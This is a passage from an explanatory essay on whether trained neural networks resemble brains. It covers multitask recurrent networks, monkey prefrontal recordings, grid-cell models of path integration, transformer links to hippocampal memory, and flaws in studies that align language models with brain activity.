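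An example with two neurons shows how. Their activity is measured relative to its resting level, so it can be negative. Red adds the pattern (2, 1) and green subtracts it. A tee shape adds (−1, 2) and a bunny shape subtracts it. Both neurons respond to both colour and shape, but the two patterns are at right angles, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Either feature can therefore change without affecting the signal for the other. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible activity patterns. Here, the colour subspace is the direction of (2, 1) and the shape subspace is the direction of (−1, 2).

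If a context signal keeps the relevant feature at full strength and shrinks the other to a fifth, then under the colour rule a red bunny produces (2, 1) − 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.2, 0.6). The colour signal is the dot product of this activity with (2, 1), divided by 5, and the shape signal is the same calculation with (−1, 2). The animal looks to the lower right if the sum of the two signals is positive.

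| Rule | Activity | Colour signal | Shape signal | Sum | Response to a red bunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | (2.2, 0.6) | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Lower right |
| Shape | (1.4, −1.8) | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 | Upper left |

The context signal multiplies each feature by a number, much as attention multiplies values by weights. But an ordinary recurrent network can select features without attention, by using addition to get a similar effect. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 1 for red and 0 for green normally outputs those numbers. If the rule input adds −2, the unit outputs 0 for both colours, as if its output had been multiplied by 0.

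Another solution is to have a separate code for every combination of stimulus and task. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people direct their behaviour towards goals, explains that separate codes protect tasks from each other, but what someone learns in one task doesn't help with the next. Shared parts make new tasks easier to put together but allow interference. For example, someone who talks while typing a message may accidentally say a word they meant to type.

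### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

In 2019, a group of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks to each perform 20 tasks like those they commonly give to animals. The networks received stimuli at various angles on a circle and responded with an angle. An additional input indicated the current task. Some groups of units served a particular family of tasks, such as those requiring a response opposite to the stimulus, and silencing such a group mainly impaired that family.

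The networks could also perform some tasks when their rule input was made by adding and subtracting the inputs for other tasks. For example, they responded opposite after a delay when given the input for "respond opposite", plus the input for "respond after a delay", minus the input for "respond". This failed for a task that required them to judge whether two stimuli matched.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 similar tasks to explain how the networks reuse parts of tasks (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*). They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the inputs are constant. Stable fixed points attract nearby activity, so they can serve as a memory. For example, a ring of them can store an angle after the stimulus has gone. Driscoll and colleagues call the behaviour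 around a set of fixed points a "dynamical motif" when it does one job, such as remembering an angle or choosing between two categories.

Researchers tested whether two tasks shared a motif by changing the rule input from one task's to the other's in steps of 5% and locating the fixed points at each step. If a fixed point moves smoothly from the first input to the second, both tasks probably use it. An abrupt jump suggests that they don't, though the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another path between the two inputs.

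Two of the tasks required remembering an angle, then responding towards it in one task and in the opposite direction in the other. While the stimulus was present, activity moved towards a different fixed point in each task. Both tasks then used the same ring, which stored the angle of the coming response. During the delay, the ring lay in directions that had no effect on the output, and at the signal to respond it rotated into directions that did. Two tasks that required sorting stimuli into categories also shared fixed points, but a task with an immediate response towards a stimulus and a task with a delayed response away from it did not.

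Driscoll and colleagues found causal evidence by silencing units. Silencing one group reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The ring for these tasks no longer rotated properly at the signal to respond, but activity during the stimulus barely changed.

The sharing of motifs across tasks is a better candidate for a principled resemblance between brains and trained networks than the grouping of units. Distinct groups appeared in networks whose units could only have positive activity. When units could also have negative activity, the shared motifs remained but were spread across units, so the groups depend on an incidental design choice. The shared motifs appeared in every design tested, including much larger networks without noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain them.

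Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tasks themselves, which consist of recurring parts. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) supports this, reporting that feedforward networks develop separate, reusable codes for the variables behind their tasks, even when only a fraction of the tasks depend closely on those variables. As with the symbol-like signals in small networks trained on ABA puzzles, varied experience seems to matter more than attention.

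Reuse also helped the networks learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network of 256 units on other tasks, then taught it the delayed opposite response task by adjusting only the 256 connections from that task's rule input, leaving the 65,536 connections among the units fixed. Networks learned the new task quickly after practising only two others, one with an opposite response and one with a remembered angle. Networks that had never practised an opposite response learned slowly and less reliably. The method also worked less well for tasks that required judging whether two stimuli matched, because these used motifs that no other task used.

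### New tasks from instructions

People can often do a new task without practice once someone explains it. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) used a pretrained language model to turn written instructions into vectors, which they gave to recurrent networks along with the stimuli. They trained the networks on 45 of 50 tasks and tested them on the other five without further practice, then repeated this with different tasks held back.

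| How the network learned which task to do | Average accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| An unrelated code for each task | 39% |
| Instructions processed by GPT-2 | 57% |
| Counts of the words in the instructions | 64% |
| Instructions processed by the largest GPT-2 | 68% |
| Instructions processed by the large version of SBERT | 83% |
| A hand-written code for the parts of each task | 88% |

SBERT is a language model with extra training on how the meanings of sentences relate, while GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word. The largest GPT-2 did little better than word counts, so ability with language was not enough, and the vector also had to represent how tasks related to one another.

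Two tests support this explanation. When Riveland and Pouget paired one new task's stimuli with another's instructions, performance dropped most in the best networks, so those networks must have been relying on the instructions. Riveland and Pouget also trained a classifier to tell "choose the stronger stimulus" from "choose the weaker stimulus" using network activity from tasks with one type of input, then tested it on tasks with another. Networks whose classifiers transferred better also did better on new tasks (correlation 0.61).

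On one new task, choosing the weaker stimulus in the first of two input types, the network with the language model SBERT scored 82%, while the one with the largest GPT-2 scored 6%. Single units in the SBERT network reversed their preferences when the instruction reversed the task. Riveland and Pouget predict that neurons in people following instructions will do the same.

These networks use attention only to interpret the instruction, which is done by transformer language models. The part that turns stimuli into responses is recurrent. Their success also depends on how much new tasks overlap with practised ones. When the researchers left several tasks from the same family out of training, the best networks fell to about 72%, about the same as the network with the hand-written code.

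Networks with the same skills can still have incompatible internal codes. In another experiment, a network inferred a task from feedback and generated a description of it in words for a partner network. Partners trained on all the tasks scored 93% with these descriptions but 31% with a copy of the first network's internal code, although all the networks had the same architecture. This doesn't refute contravariance, because the codes might still match after some reordering or linear transformation.

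### Shared signals in monkeys

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable parts in the brains of two macaques. The animals learned three tasks, including the colour and shape rules from the example above.

| Task | What matters | Correct eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right. |
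| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right. |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right. |

C1 combines the colour judgement of C2 with the pair of responses used in S1. The monkeys did one task for a block of trials, and the task changed once they were performing well. No cue on the screen indicated which task was next, so they had to work it out from rewards. They recognised C2 quickly, since it alone used the other pair of responses, and were 85% correct by trial 15. They took longer to tell S1 from C1, and between trials 15 and 75 their accuracy rose from 47% to 71% on S1 and from 62% to 77% on C1.

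Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for following rules. They recorded from another 601 in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex, anterior inferior temporal cortex and striatum. They then trained a classifier to tell red from green using activity during C2, and tested it on activity during C1. The classifier worked in the prefrontal cortex, and so did one trained on C1 and tested on C2.

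Timing suggests that the colour classifier detected colour rather than eye movement. It began to work about 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, while a classifier for the response, trained on S1 and tested on C1, began to work at about 128 milliseconds. Tafazoli and colleagues also argue that the classifier must have detected colour because the two tasks required different eye movements. This is weaker evidence and does not fully rule out movement, because red required a movement to the right in both tasks and green a movement to the left. The researchers also carried out further controls for movement.

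The colour signal was shared mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Colour classifiers transferred less well and later in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and temporal cortex, and did not transfer in the striatum. The response signal was shared between S1 and C1 in all five regions.

The strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the strength of the response signal shortly afterwards. During C1, this held only for the upper-left and lower-right responses, and during C2 it held for the other pair. The same colour signal therefore seems to lead to different responses depending on the task.

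### How the animals' inferred task changed the signals

Tafazoli and colleagues estimated which task the monkeys thought they were doing by training another classifier to distinguish S1 from C1 using prefrontal activity before the stimulus appeared. They trained it on late trials, when the animals were performing well, and applied it to the start of new blocks. The table shows results from blocks of C1 when the animals had last used these responses for S1. Chance is 50% in each case.

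| Accuracy of the classifier for | Around trial 40 | Around trial 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Current task | 42% | 54% |
| Colour | 64% | 69% |
| Shape | 53% | 49% |

At first, activity favoured S1 and still carried some information about shape. As the animals discovered that colour mattered, the colour signal grew and the shape signal faded. The colour signal was also stronger when the task signal favoured C1. The response signal didn't change reliably, which makes sense because S1 and C1 use the same responses.

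The two-neuron example would produce this pattern if the context signal changed gradually. However, the changes are only a few percentage points and come from two monkeys. They also don't show that the task signal caused the other two to change, because all three could have changed together as the monkeys learned from rewards.

### How close the match is

The monkeys and the recurrent networks resemble each other in several respects, but the evidence is not the same on both sides.

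| | Recurrent networks | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | A separate input or an instruction | Inferred from rewards |
| What tasks share | Fixed points for memory, categories and responses | Subspaces for colour and response |
| Effect of context | Moves activity towards the relevant fixed points, and in some networks amplifies the relevant stimulus | Strengthens the relevant feature and weakens the other |
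| Evidence that a shared part matters | Silencing units impairs only the tasks that need it | The colour signal predicts the later response signal |
| Learning a new combination | Fast if the parts are familiar | Unknown |

The last row matters most for compositionality. The monkeys trained on all three tasks for months, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing S1 and C2 helped them learn C1. Knowing those tasks also wouldn't have been enough to perform C1 at the first attempt, because an animal could know how to judge colour and how to look to the upper left or lower right without knowing which colour went with which side. Tafazoli and colleagues leave testing whether shared signals speed up learning to future work.

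Some sharing would also occur without learned reuse. Even in a network with random connections, the same colour input reaches the same units in every task, so a colour classifier trained on one task might work on another. Driscoll and colleagues addressed this problem by showing that trained networks organised the tasks more like one another than like untrained networks. For the monkeys, the best evidence against explaining transfer by shared input alone is that transfer was weaker outside the prefrontal cortex and that the signals changed with the inferred task.

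Brains don't always share codes between tasks. Tafazoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different tasks used their own codes for the same stimuli or movements. They had reason to expect separate codes in their own experiment too, since months of training could have produced them to reduce interference. They suggest that their tasks favoured sharing because the animals had to keep working out which rule applied.

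The order in which a network learns its tasks may also affect how closely it resembles a brain, even when the architecture is the same and the tasks are similar. In the 2019 experiments, networks trained on all the tasks together developed many units devoted to just one of two context-dependent tasks. Networks that learned tasks one after another, with a method that protected old learning, had more units that took part in both. Recordings from monkeys' frontal eye fields looked more like the networks trained in sequence.

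A shared ability to transfer knowledge doesn't imply a shared code either. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory by Albert Wakhloo, William Slatton and SueYeon Chung that uses four properties of a system's activity to predict how well it will generalise. These include how many independent directions the activity spans and how well it separates different features. The theory worked for artificial networks and for recordings from rats and monkeys. But a change in one property can offset a change in another, so two very different codes can generalise equally well. The theory could therefore fit both a monkey and a network even if they separate colour from shape to different degrees.

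### What attention adds, and when

Recurrent networks can reuse parts of tasks without attention, but attention might still make reuse easier. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) compares three kinds of small network. One was a multilayer perceptron that received the stimulus and the task cues together. The other two processed the cues in a separate stream, which influenced the processing of the stimulus at two stages. One of these multiplied the stimulus signals by the cue signals, and the other joined the two sets of signals. Both methods are attention in the psychological sense of selecting what is relevant, but neither matches queries with keys as a transformer does.

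Each task had a sensory cue, such as "colour" or "shape", and a motor cue, such as "index finger" or "middle finger". Red might mean "left" whichever finger the network had to use, so a network that had learned the parts had all the information it needed for a new combination, unlike the monkeys learning C1.

Pairing four sensory cues with four motor cues gives 16 possible tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on some of these combinations and tested them on others. They then trained the networks on the new combinations and checked whether the networks could still do the old ones.

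| Tasks in the first round of training | New tasks, perceptron | New tasks, attention | Old tasks afterwards, perceptron | Old tasks afterwards, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 44% | 54–81% | 71% | 85–93% |
| 12 of 16 | 66% | 76–95% | 88% | 96–98% |

Attention did not help when the training tasks had too little in common. With two cues of each kind and only two training tasks, all the networks scored about 25% on new tasks, which is chance. If a network is trained only on "colour, index finger" and "shape, middle finger", the colour cue always comes with the index finger, so training gives the network no basis for treating the two cues as separate parts.

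The overlap between tasks mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues drew each set of tasks as a graph, with cues as nodes and tasks as edges. For example, "colour, index finger", "shape, index finger" and "shape, middle finger" form a connected chain. Without the middle task, the graph falls into two pieces. They compared four sets of eight tasks:

- In the two connected sets, the attention-based networks scored 54% to 88% on new tasks and the perceptron 38% to 43%.
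- In the two disconnected sets, the attention-based networks scored 0% to 65% and the perceptron 0% to 16%.

Among connected sets, shorter paths between cues generally helped the attention-based networks generalise further, but didn't reliably help the perceptron. Shorter paths also made the perceptron forget more of its old tasks, probably because it couldn't keep overlapping tasks separate.

The internal measurements explain only part of the networks' performance. With enough varied tasks, the attention-based networks developed one group of units sensitive to the sensory cue and another sensitive to the motor cue. This separation was about the same for connected and disconnected sets, but performance was very different. A network can therefore have separate parts and still fail to recombine them, so finding separate subspaces in a brain would not show that the animal could recombine them.

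The experiment supports a role for selective routing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Unlike the perceptron, the attention-based networks had a separate stream for the cues, and the researchers gave them two stages of selection because they expected one to handle sensory parts and the other motor parts. They also didn't test a recurrent network. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that standard networks can generalise to new combinations if the networks and their training sets are large enough and the training covers the range of tasks well. Attention may therefore help most in small networks with limited training.

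### People and new instructions

People need far less practice than either the monkeys or the networks. Badre describes experiments in which people receive instructions that combine familiar stimuli, rules and responses in new ways, and can respond correctly on the first trial. In brain scans taken during these tasks, classifiers that identify parts of a task from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex work for both familiar and new combinations, which is similar to what Tafazoli and colleagues found in monkeys. Scans average over many neurons, so they can't show whether individual neurons change their preferences as Riveland and Pouget predict.

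Riveland and Pouget's networks come closest to this ability, but they scored 83% on new tasks after extensive training on 45 related ones, and they used a model already trained on language. People also bring a lifetime of practice to new tasks, so they could learn them quickly without having a better mechanism for combining parts. The same applies to children who learn relational tasks quickly.

Giving people and networks the same limited training is more informative. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (2022), people learned which locations went with some coloured shapes and then had to find the locations for others. Under some conditions, people could do this but standard networks could not. The researchers then adapted the networks until they matched human performance, including how it varied with the order of training. The standard networks' failure shows that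 training on the same task doesn't automatically produce human-like generalisation. The adapted networks' match is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because the researchers changed the networks to get it.

A prediction made before seeing human results would be stronger evidence, and Badre describes one study that comes close. Researchers trained networks on pairs of tasks and used them to predict which pairs would share a subspace. People learned those pairs more efficiently. There are other possible explanations, such as that tasks sharing a subspace in a network look more alike to people. But the result did not require fitting the networks to human learning, and it concerns the benefit of reuse, which the monkey recordings could not test.

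## Whether brain-like spatial codes follow from the task or from modelling choices

Published results don't always make clear how much researchers had to adjust a network to make it match a brain. Neuroscientists have argued about this in most detail over the cells that mammals use to track their location.

A place cell fires when an animal is in one place, or sometimes in any of several. Place cells are in the hippocampus, a brain structure critical for memory. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells form a handful of groups called modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. A module's pattern repeats, so one module can't identify a position alone, but several together can. For example, on a line, a module that repeats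 every 3 steps and another that repeats every 4 can together distinguish 12 positions.

This system matters for higher cognition because it seems to represent many kinds of relations. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cites Howard Eichenbaum's view that the hippocampus connects items, contexts, places and events. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, cite evidence that grid cells also help organise things other than space. A family tree, for example, has rules like those of a map. Going north, east, south and west leads back to the start, and going from a girl to her parent, to the parent's sibling and to that sibling's niece can lead back to the girl.

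### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine as a transformer

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine is a neural network model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. It moves around a grid of squares, each containing a random object, and has to predict the next object. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should predict the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig. The objects change from one environment to the next, but the layout follows the same rules, so learning the rules helps the model predict objects in new environments.

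The model has two parts. One does path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. It updates a location code g with a learned matrix W for each action a:

gₜ₊₁ = σ(gₜWₐ)

where σ is a nonlinear function. The other part is a memory that binds each location code to the object x found there.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that retrieval from this memory is nearly the same operation as attention:

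- The memory represents each experience as a vector p, which contains every number in g multiplied by every number in x.
- It stores the experiences together in one matrix, the sum of pᵀp over all of them.
- Multiplying a query q by this matrix gives Σ (q·p) p, so each experience counts in proportion to its match with the query.
- If the query contains only the current location, the match depends on the dot product of the current and stored location codes. Apart from constant factors, the retrieved object is Σ (gₜ·g) x.

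The location codes thus act as queries and keys, and the objects as values. The main difference from attention is the lack of a softmax. The derivation covers a single step of retrieval without the model's usual nonlinearity, and it assumes the constant factors are the same for all memories.

For the animals above, a location code could be two numbers. The first is −1 in the west and 1 in the east, and the second is −1 in the south and 1 in the north. Each step reverses the sign of one number, so the four steps from the cat lead back to (−1, −1).

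| Remembered object | Location code | Match with (−1, −1) | Weight after softmax (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−1, −1) | 2 | 0.65 |
| Dog | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Frog | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.04 |
| Pig | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.16 |

Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer along these lines. It differs from an ordinary one in three main ways:

- Queries and keys come only from the location codes, through the same matrix, and values come only from the objects. In an ordinary transformer, all three come from vectors that mix content and position.
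- The network attends only to earlier steps, as many language models also do.
- The network works out its position codes as it moves, using the learned matrices. An ordinary transformer typically has fixed codes for first place, second place and so on.

They also made smaller changes. For example, the network stored only new combinations of object and location, and it corrected errors in its location code by looking up where it had last seen the same object.

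After training, some units in the position codes had lattice patterns like those of grid cells, and others fired in parallel bands, as some entorhinal cells do. The units that computed the softmax resembled place cells, which is not very surprising because each of these units stands for one memory and the network retrieves memories by location.

The grid patterns appeared in the recurrent part of the network, not in attention. Gershman and colleagues note that the fixed position codes of an ordinary transformer would not have produced these spatial codes. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) adds that the division into modules was built into these models.

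Whittington and colleagues base their claim of a close relationship on the mathematics, not on the matching spatial codes. The mathematics is the sounder basis, but it connects a transformer to a model of the hippocampus. How far it connects transformers to the hippocampus itself depends on that model's accuracy.

### Eleven thousand networks

Several groups had reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop units like grid cells, which suggested that the task explains why brains have grid cells. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested that idea by training more than 11,000 recurrent networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide, and had to report where it was.

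Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score to count. The researchers also concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so a broader search would probably have found an even smaller share of networks with grid-like units.

The result depended mainly on the training target, meaning how the network's output had to encode its position. Many targets imitated place cells, with each output unit most active at its own location.

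| Training target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | No |
| A simple bump of activity around each spot | No |
| A bump with a ring of inhibition around it, in one specific form | Yes, if the width was suitable, but generally only one module |
| The same form, with varied widths and several bumps per unit | No |

Networks could track position well with all of these targets. The last one is most like real place cells, which vary in width and often fire in several places.

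Even with the ring of inhibition, the target did not reliably produce good grids. In 1,086 runs with a more general version of this target and settings that were promising in theory, only one run produced grids as good as those from the specific form. Two repeats of that run from different random starting points failed. The lattice spacing depended on the target width the researchers chose, so the networks did not predict the spacing found in animals. Several earlier papers had described a target that didn't produce grids, while their code used one that did.

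### When grid patterns should appear

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already proposed an explanation of why the target matters, first in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and then more fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). A network has to produce the target from the activity of its hidden units. The theory treats the target as a sum of waves across the floor and predicts that the hidden units will come to represent the strongest waves.

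A one-dimensional example shows why the inhibition matters. Take the simple bump e^(−x²/2), and add inhibition by subtracting a wider bump of half the height, ½e^(−x²/8). Apart from a constant factor, a wave of frequency k has strength e^(−k²/2) in the simple bump and e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²) in the bump with inhibition.

| Frequency of the wave | Simple bump | Bump with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant activity) | 1 | 0 |
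| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The strongest component of the simple bump is constant, so it has no pattern. With inhibition, the strongest component is a wave that repeats every 6.5 units of distance (an angular frequency of about 0.96). Doubling the widths of both bumps would double this distance, which explains why the spacing of the networks' grids followed the width of the target.

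On a two-dimensional floor, waves of the best frequency can run in any direction, and many combinations of them are equally good under the theory. Requiring activity to be non-negative, as firing rates are, favours a hexagonal pattern. Two waves at right angles make a square pattern with values from −2 to 2, while three waves at 60° to one another, with their crests aligned, make a hexagonal pattern with values from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern has shallower troughs and higher peaks, so it loses less when activity can't go below zero.

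Sorscher and colleagues found the predicted patterns in three architectures. Broad bumps without inhibition produced square grids, bumps with inhibition produced irregular patterns, and bumps with inhibition and non-negative activity produced hexagonal grids. One of the three networks did no path integration. These results support the theory, but they also show that path integration did not make the grids hexagonal.

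Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly to the 2022 study. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe the reply and dispute it. According to them, it made three main points:

- **The theory already accounted for the failures.** Schaeffer and colleagues answer that even targets that met the theory's conditions produced grids only occasionally.
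- **Grids survive changes in the target's width.** They answer that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
- **Simple bumps can also produce lattices.** They answer that this required a different architecture, and that the lattices were square. The lattices disappeared when the researchers reduced dropout, the random silencing of units during training, but the network could still track its position.

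This account of Sorscher and colleagues' reply comes from their opponents, but both sides agree that the training target matters a great deal. Sorscher and colleagues are right that a theory gains support when grids disappear under the conditions it predicts. Such support makes the theory a better account of trained networks, but the theory applies to brains only if brains have a similar target. Dorrell and Whittington report that simple bumps fit real place cells better than bumps with inhibition do.

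### What survives of each position

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that learning path integration does not by itself make a network develop grid cells. In terms of contravariance, the task is too easy to force one solution. Sorscher and colleagues' theory still partly explains which training targets favour which patterns. Their stronger claim, that hexagonal grids arise in path-integrating networks under simple and biologically plausible constraints, does not hold as stated, because the training target was itself a doubtful constraint.

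Path integration is still relevant. Dorrell and Whittington argue that it explains grid cell modules. If all the cells in a module fire on shifted copies of one lattice, a step north passes activity from a given cell to the same other cell wherever the animal is, so one mechanism works everywhere. Networks that only encode position can form hexagonal patterns, but their lattices tend to fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other, unlike those in real modules. Adding path integration aligns the lattices.

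Dorrell and Whittington also calculated the best code under different requirements when neurons are scarce:

| | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| The objective keeps rewarding greater separation between places that are already easy to tell apart | Place cells | One grid module |
| The objective concentrates on places that are hard to tell apart | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

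With plenty of neurons, simple place cells were best in every case. Grid cells thus seem to require a combination of path integration, a need to distinguish many places, and biological limits such as non-negative and economical firing. The sceptics had proposed a similar list in 2022, and Schaeffer and others later trained networks that developed several aligned modules under such conditions. Experiments in mice also support a role for path integration, which worsened when researchers disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact.

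Even so, trained networks may not use the same algorithm as the brain to track position. In rodents, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and estimates of the connections between these cells fit this account. Dorrell and Whittington report that standard recurrent networks instead seem to track position with band-like units, and can do so without their grid-like units. But Sorscher and colleagues had found that silencing the most grid-like units badly impaired tracking, so the role of these units is still unclear.

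Most of these theories also predict regular lattices in three dimensions, but recordings from animals moving in three dimensions show fields that look randomly scattered. Either brains have a special solution for flat surfaces or the theories are missing a constraint.

The dispute suggests a general way to test whether a network resembles the brain by coincidence or for a principled reason. Researchers should first state which choices their explanation treats as irrelevant, then vary them while the network still performs the task. If path integration alone explained grid cells, the form of the training target would not matter, but the 2022 study showed that it did. Researchers should also remove the supposed cause of the match and check that the match disappears. For example, the lattices are no longer aligned when path integration is removed. The newer explanation does better on both tests,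 since different research groups have expressed its three requirements in different mathematical forms and still obtained grid cells.

A good fit to recorded neurons can't replace these tests. Sorscher and colleagues' network predicted the activity of 778 entorhinal neurons almost as well as recordings from other animals did. But random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the recordings did about equally well.

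### Attention as a model of hippocampal memory

Recent work on attention and the hippocampus has focused more on memory than on grid patterns. Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores the keys to memories and the neocortex stores the values. The keys should be easy to tell apart, and the values should be accurate. Storing them separately could explain why people sometimes know that they know a word but can't recall it, since a query can match a key without retrieving its value.

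They also cite an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one box. A week later, the rats froze in a different box as well. Briefly returning them to the first box made their fear specific to it again, but not if the hippocampus was damaged. This fits the idea that the hippocampus holds the keys to particular memories, though it doesn't show that retrieval works by anything like a softmax.

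Showing that a model of the hippocampus has the same form as a transformer also does little to show that transformers are the models most like it. Gershman and colleagues show that several older models of memory share this form and differ only in how they measure similarity and separate similar memories. Even a simple linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a memory with keys and values.

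Researchers also disagree about whether the brain learns its keys. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns its location codes, whereas a model called Vector-HaSH uses a fixed set of grid patterns to address memories. Vector-HaSH fits evidence that grid cells keep the same relationships to one another in every environment. But its grid patterns are built in, so their resemblance to the brain's did not emerge from training.

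He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, also build the memory into their network. The network finds past events by exactly matching repeating codes, like those of grid modules, and learns only how to control this memory. Trained on sequences of up to five symbols and then given longer cycles, it reversed a sequence of a million symbols without error. The theory predicts that if the codes repeat after L steps, the network's accuracy at reversing n > L random bits should be (L + ½(n − L))/n. That is 75% when n is twice L, because the network has to guess half of the bits. Networks tested beyond their range failed as predicted. Generalizing this far is a good reason for a brain to have such a memory, but it isn't evidence that training would produce one.

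In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) come closer to testing whether an ordinary transformer develops hippocampus-like processing. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer to find rewards in simulated environments, giving it a record of earlier exploration each time. In new environments with unfamiliar sensory signals, it often went straight to a reward it had encountered only once. It took shortcuts in over 60% of the relevant tests, compared with 2% by chance.

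Fang and Rajan's network organised its representations by the structure of each environment and aligned them across environments, which is similar to roles that neuroscientists have proposed for the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Their results changed little when they varied choices that should not matter, by removing correlations between the sensory signals of nearby places or adding layers. The match is therefore less likely to be a coincidence, but it is a match to proposed functions, which are easier to reproduce than a hexagonal lattice. Whittington and colleagues matched the more specific pattern but reported fewer variations. They tried two activation functions and two layouts of the environment, far too few to establish which features of their transformer the grids depend on.

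## Whether predicting brain activity shows that a language model computes as people do

Language is a convenient place to compare transformers with human brains, because a person and a model can receive the same text. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models. They took the text that people had read or heard during brain recordings, ran it through each model, and fitted encoding models to predict people's brain activity from the model's internal activity. The models included transformers, recurrent networks and static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers whatever the context. There were three sets of recordings:

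| Method | People | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen | 10 | Short passages, read one sentence at a time |
| Electrodes on the surface of the brain | 5 | 52 sentences, read one word at a time |
| fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories |

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, summarise the three main results. The largest version of GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word, predicted brain activity best, and in one set of recordings it accounted for 100% of the "explainable" variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Transformers with random connection strengths also predicted it surprisingly well.

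Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that the brain also works by predicting words, and the third as a sign that the transformer's architecture favours brain-like processing. Guest and Martin object to this kind of inference on logical grounds, and the measurements also had problems.

### What a noise ceiling does to a score

The same sentence never produces exactly the same recording twice, so even a perfect model couldn't predict all of the activity. A noise ceiling is an estimate of how much such a model could predict. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the material. For example, *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes* describes a ceiling based on brain responses to five repetitions of one story. Researchers can also test how well other people's recordings predict a given person's.

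If a recording is the sum of a repeatable response with variance S and unrelated noise with variance N, the largest share of the variance a model can explain, called the ceiling, is S / (S + N). With S = 1 and N = 19, the ceiling is 5%. Researchers divide the model's score by the ceiling, so a model that explains 4% of the total variance gets a corrected score of 80%. If they had estimated the ceiling at 4%, the same model would have scored 100%.

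The correction makes it fairer to compare brain regions with different noise levels, but it can make a weak prediction look nearly complete. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) used a stricter procedure without the correction and found that the largest GPT-2 explained about 3.4% of the variance in brain activity when people read passages. Every repeatable response also counts as explainable under the ceiling, including responses to sentence length.

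### How neighbouring sentences inflated the fit

Schrimpf and colleagues picked their test recordings at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training set and the test set. This is a problem because brain activity drifts slowly for reasons that may be unrelated to the text.

Suppose a region's activity is 5, 6, 7 and 6 during the four sentences of one passage, and 1, 2, 1 and 2 during those of another, only because the person was more alert at first. If the researchers hold back the third sentence of the first passage, a model whose only input is which passage a sentence came from can average the other three and predict 5.7. That is much closer to 7 than the average of all the remaining sentences, which is 3.3. If they hold back the whole first passage, the model has no activity from that passage to average.

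Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language and represents sentences or words as similar if they were close together in time. With random test sets, GPT-2 did not predict brain activity significantly better than their model in any of the three sets of recordings. Their model also accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 explained in the passages, over half in the separate sentences and nearly all in the stories.

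The researchers then held back whole passages, sentences or stories. GPT-2 still predicted some brain activity, but several of the 2021 results disappeared:

- Among transformers and recurrent networks, those that were better at predicting the next word no longer had a reliably better fit. A correlation appeared only when static word vectors, which do badly at both, were included.
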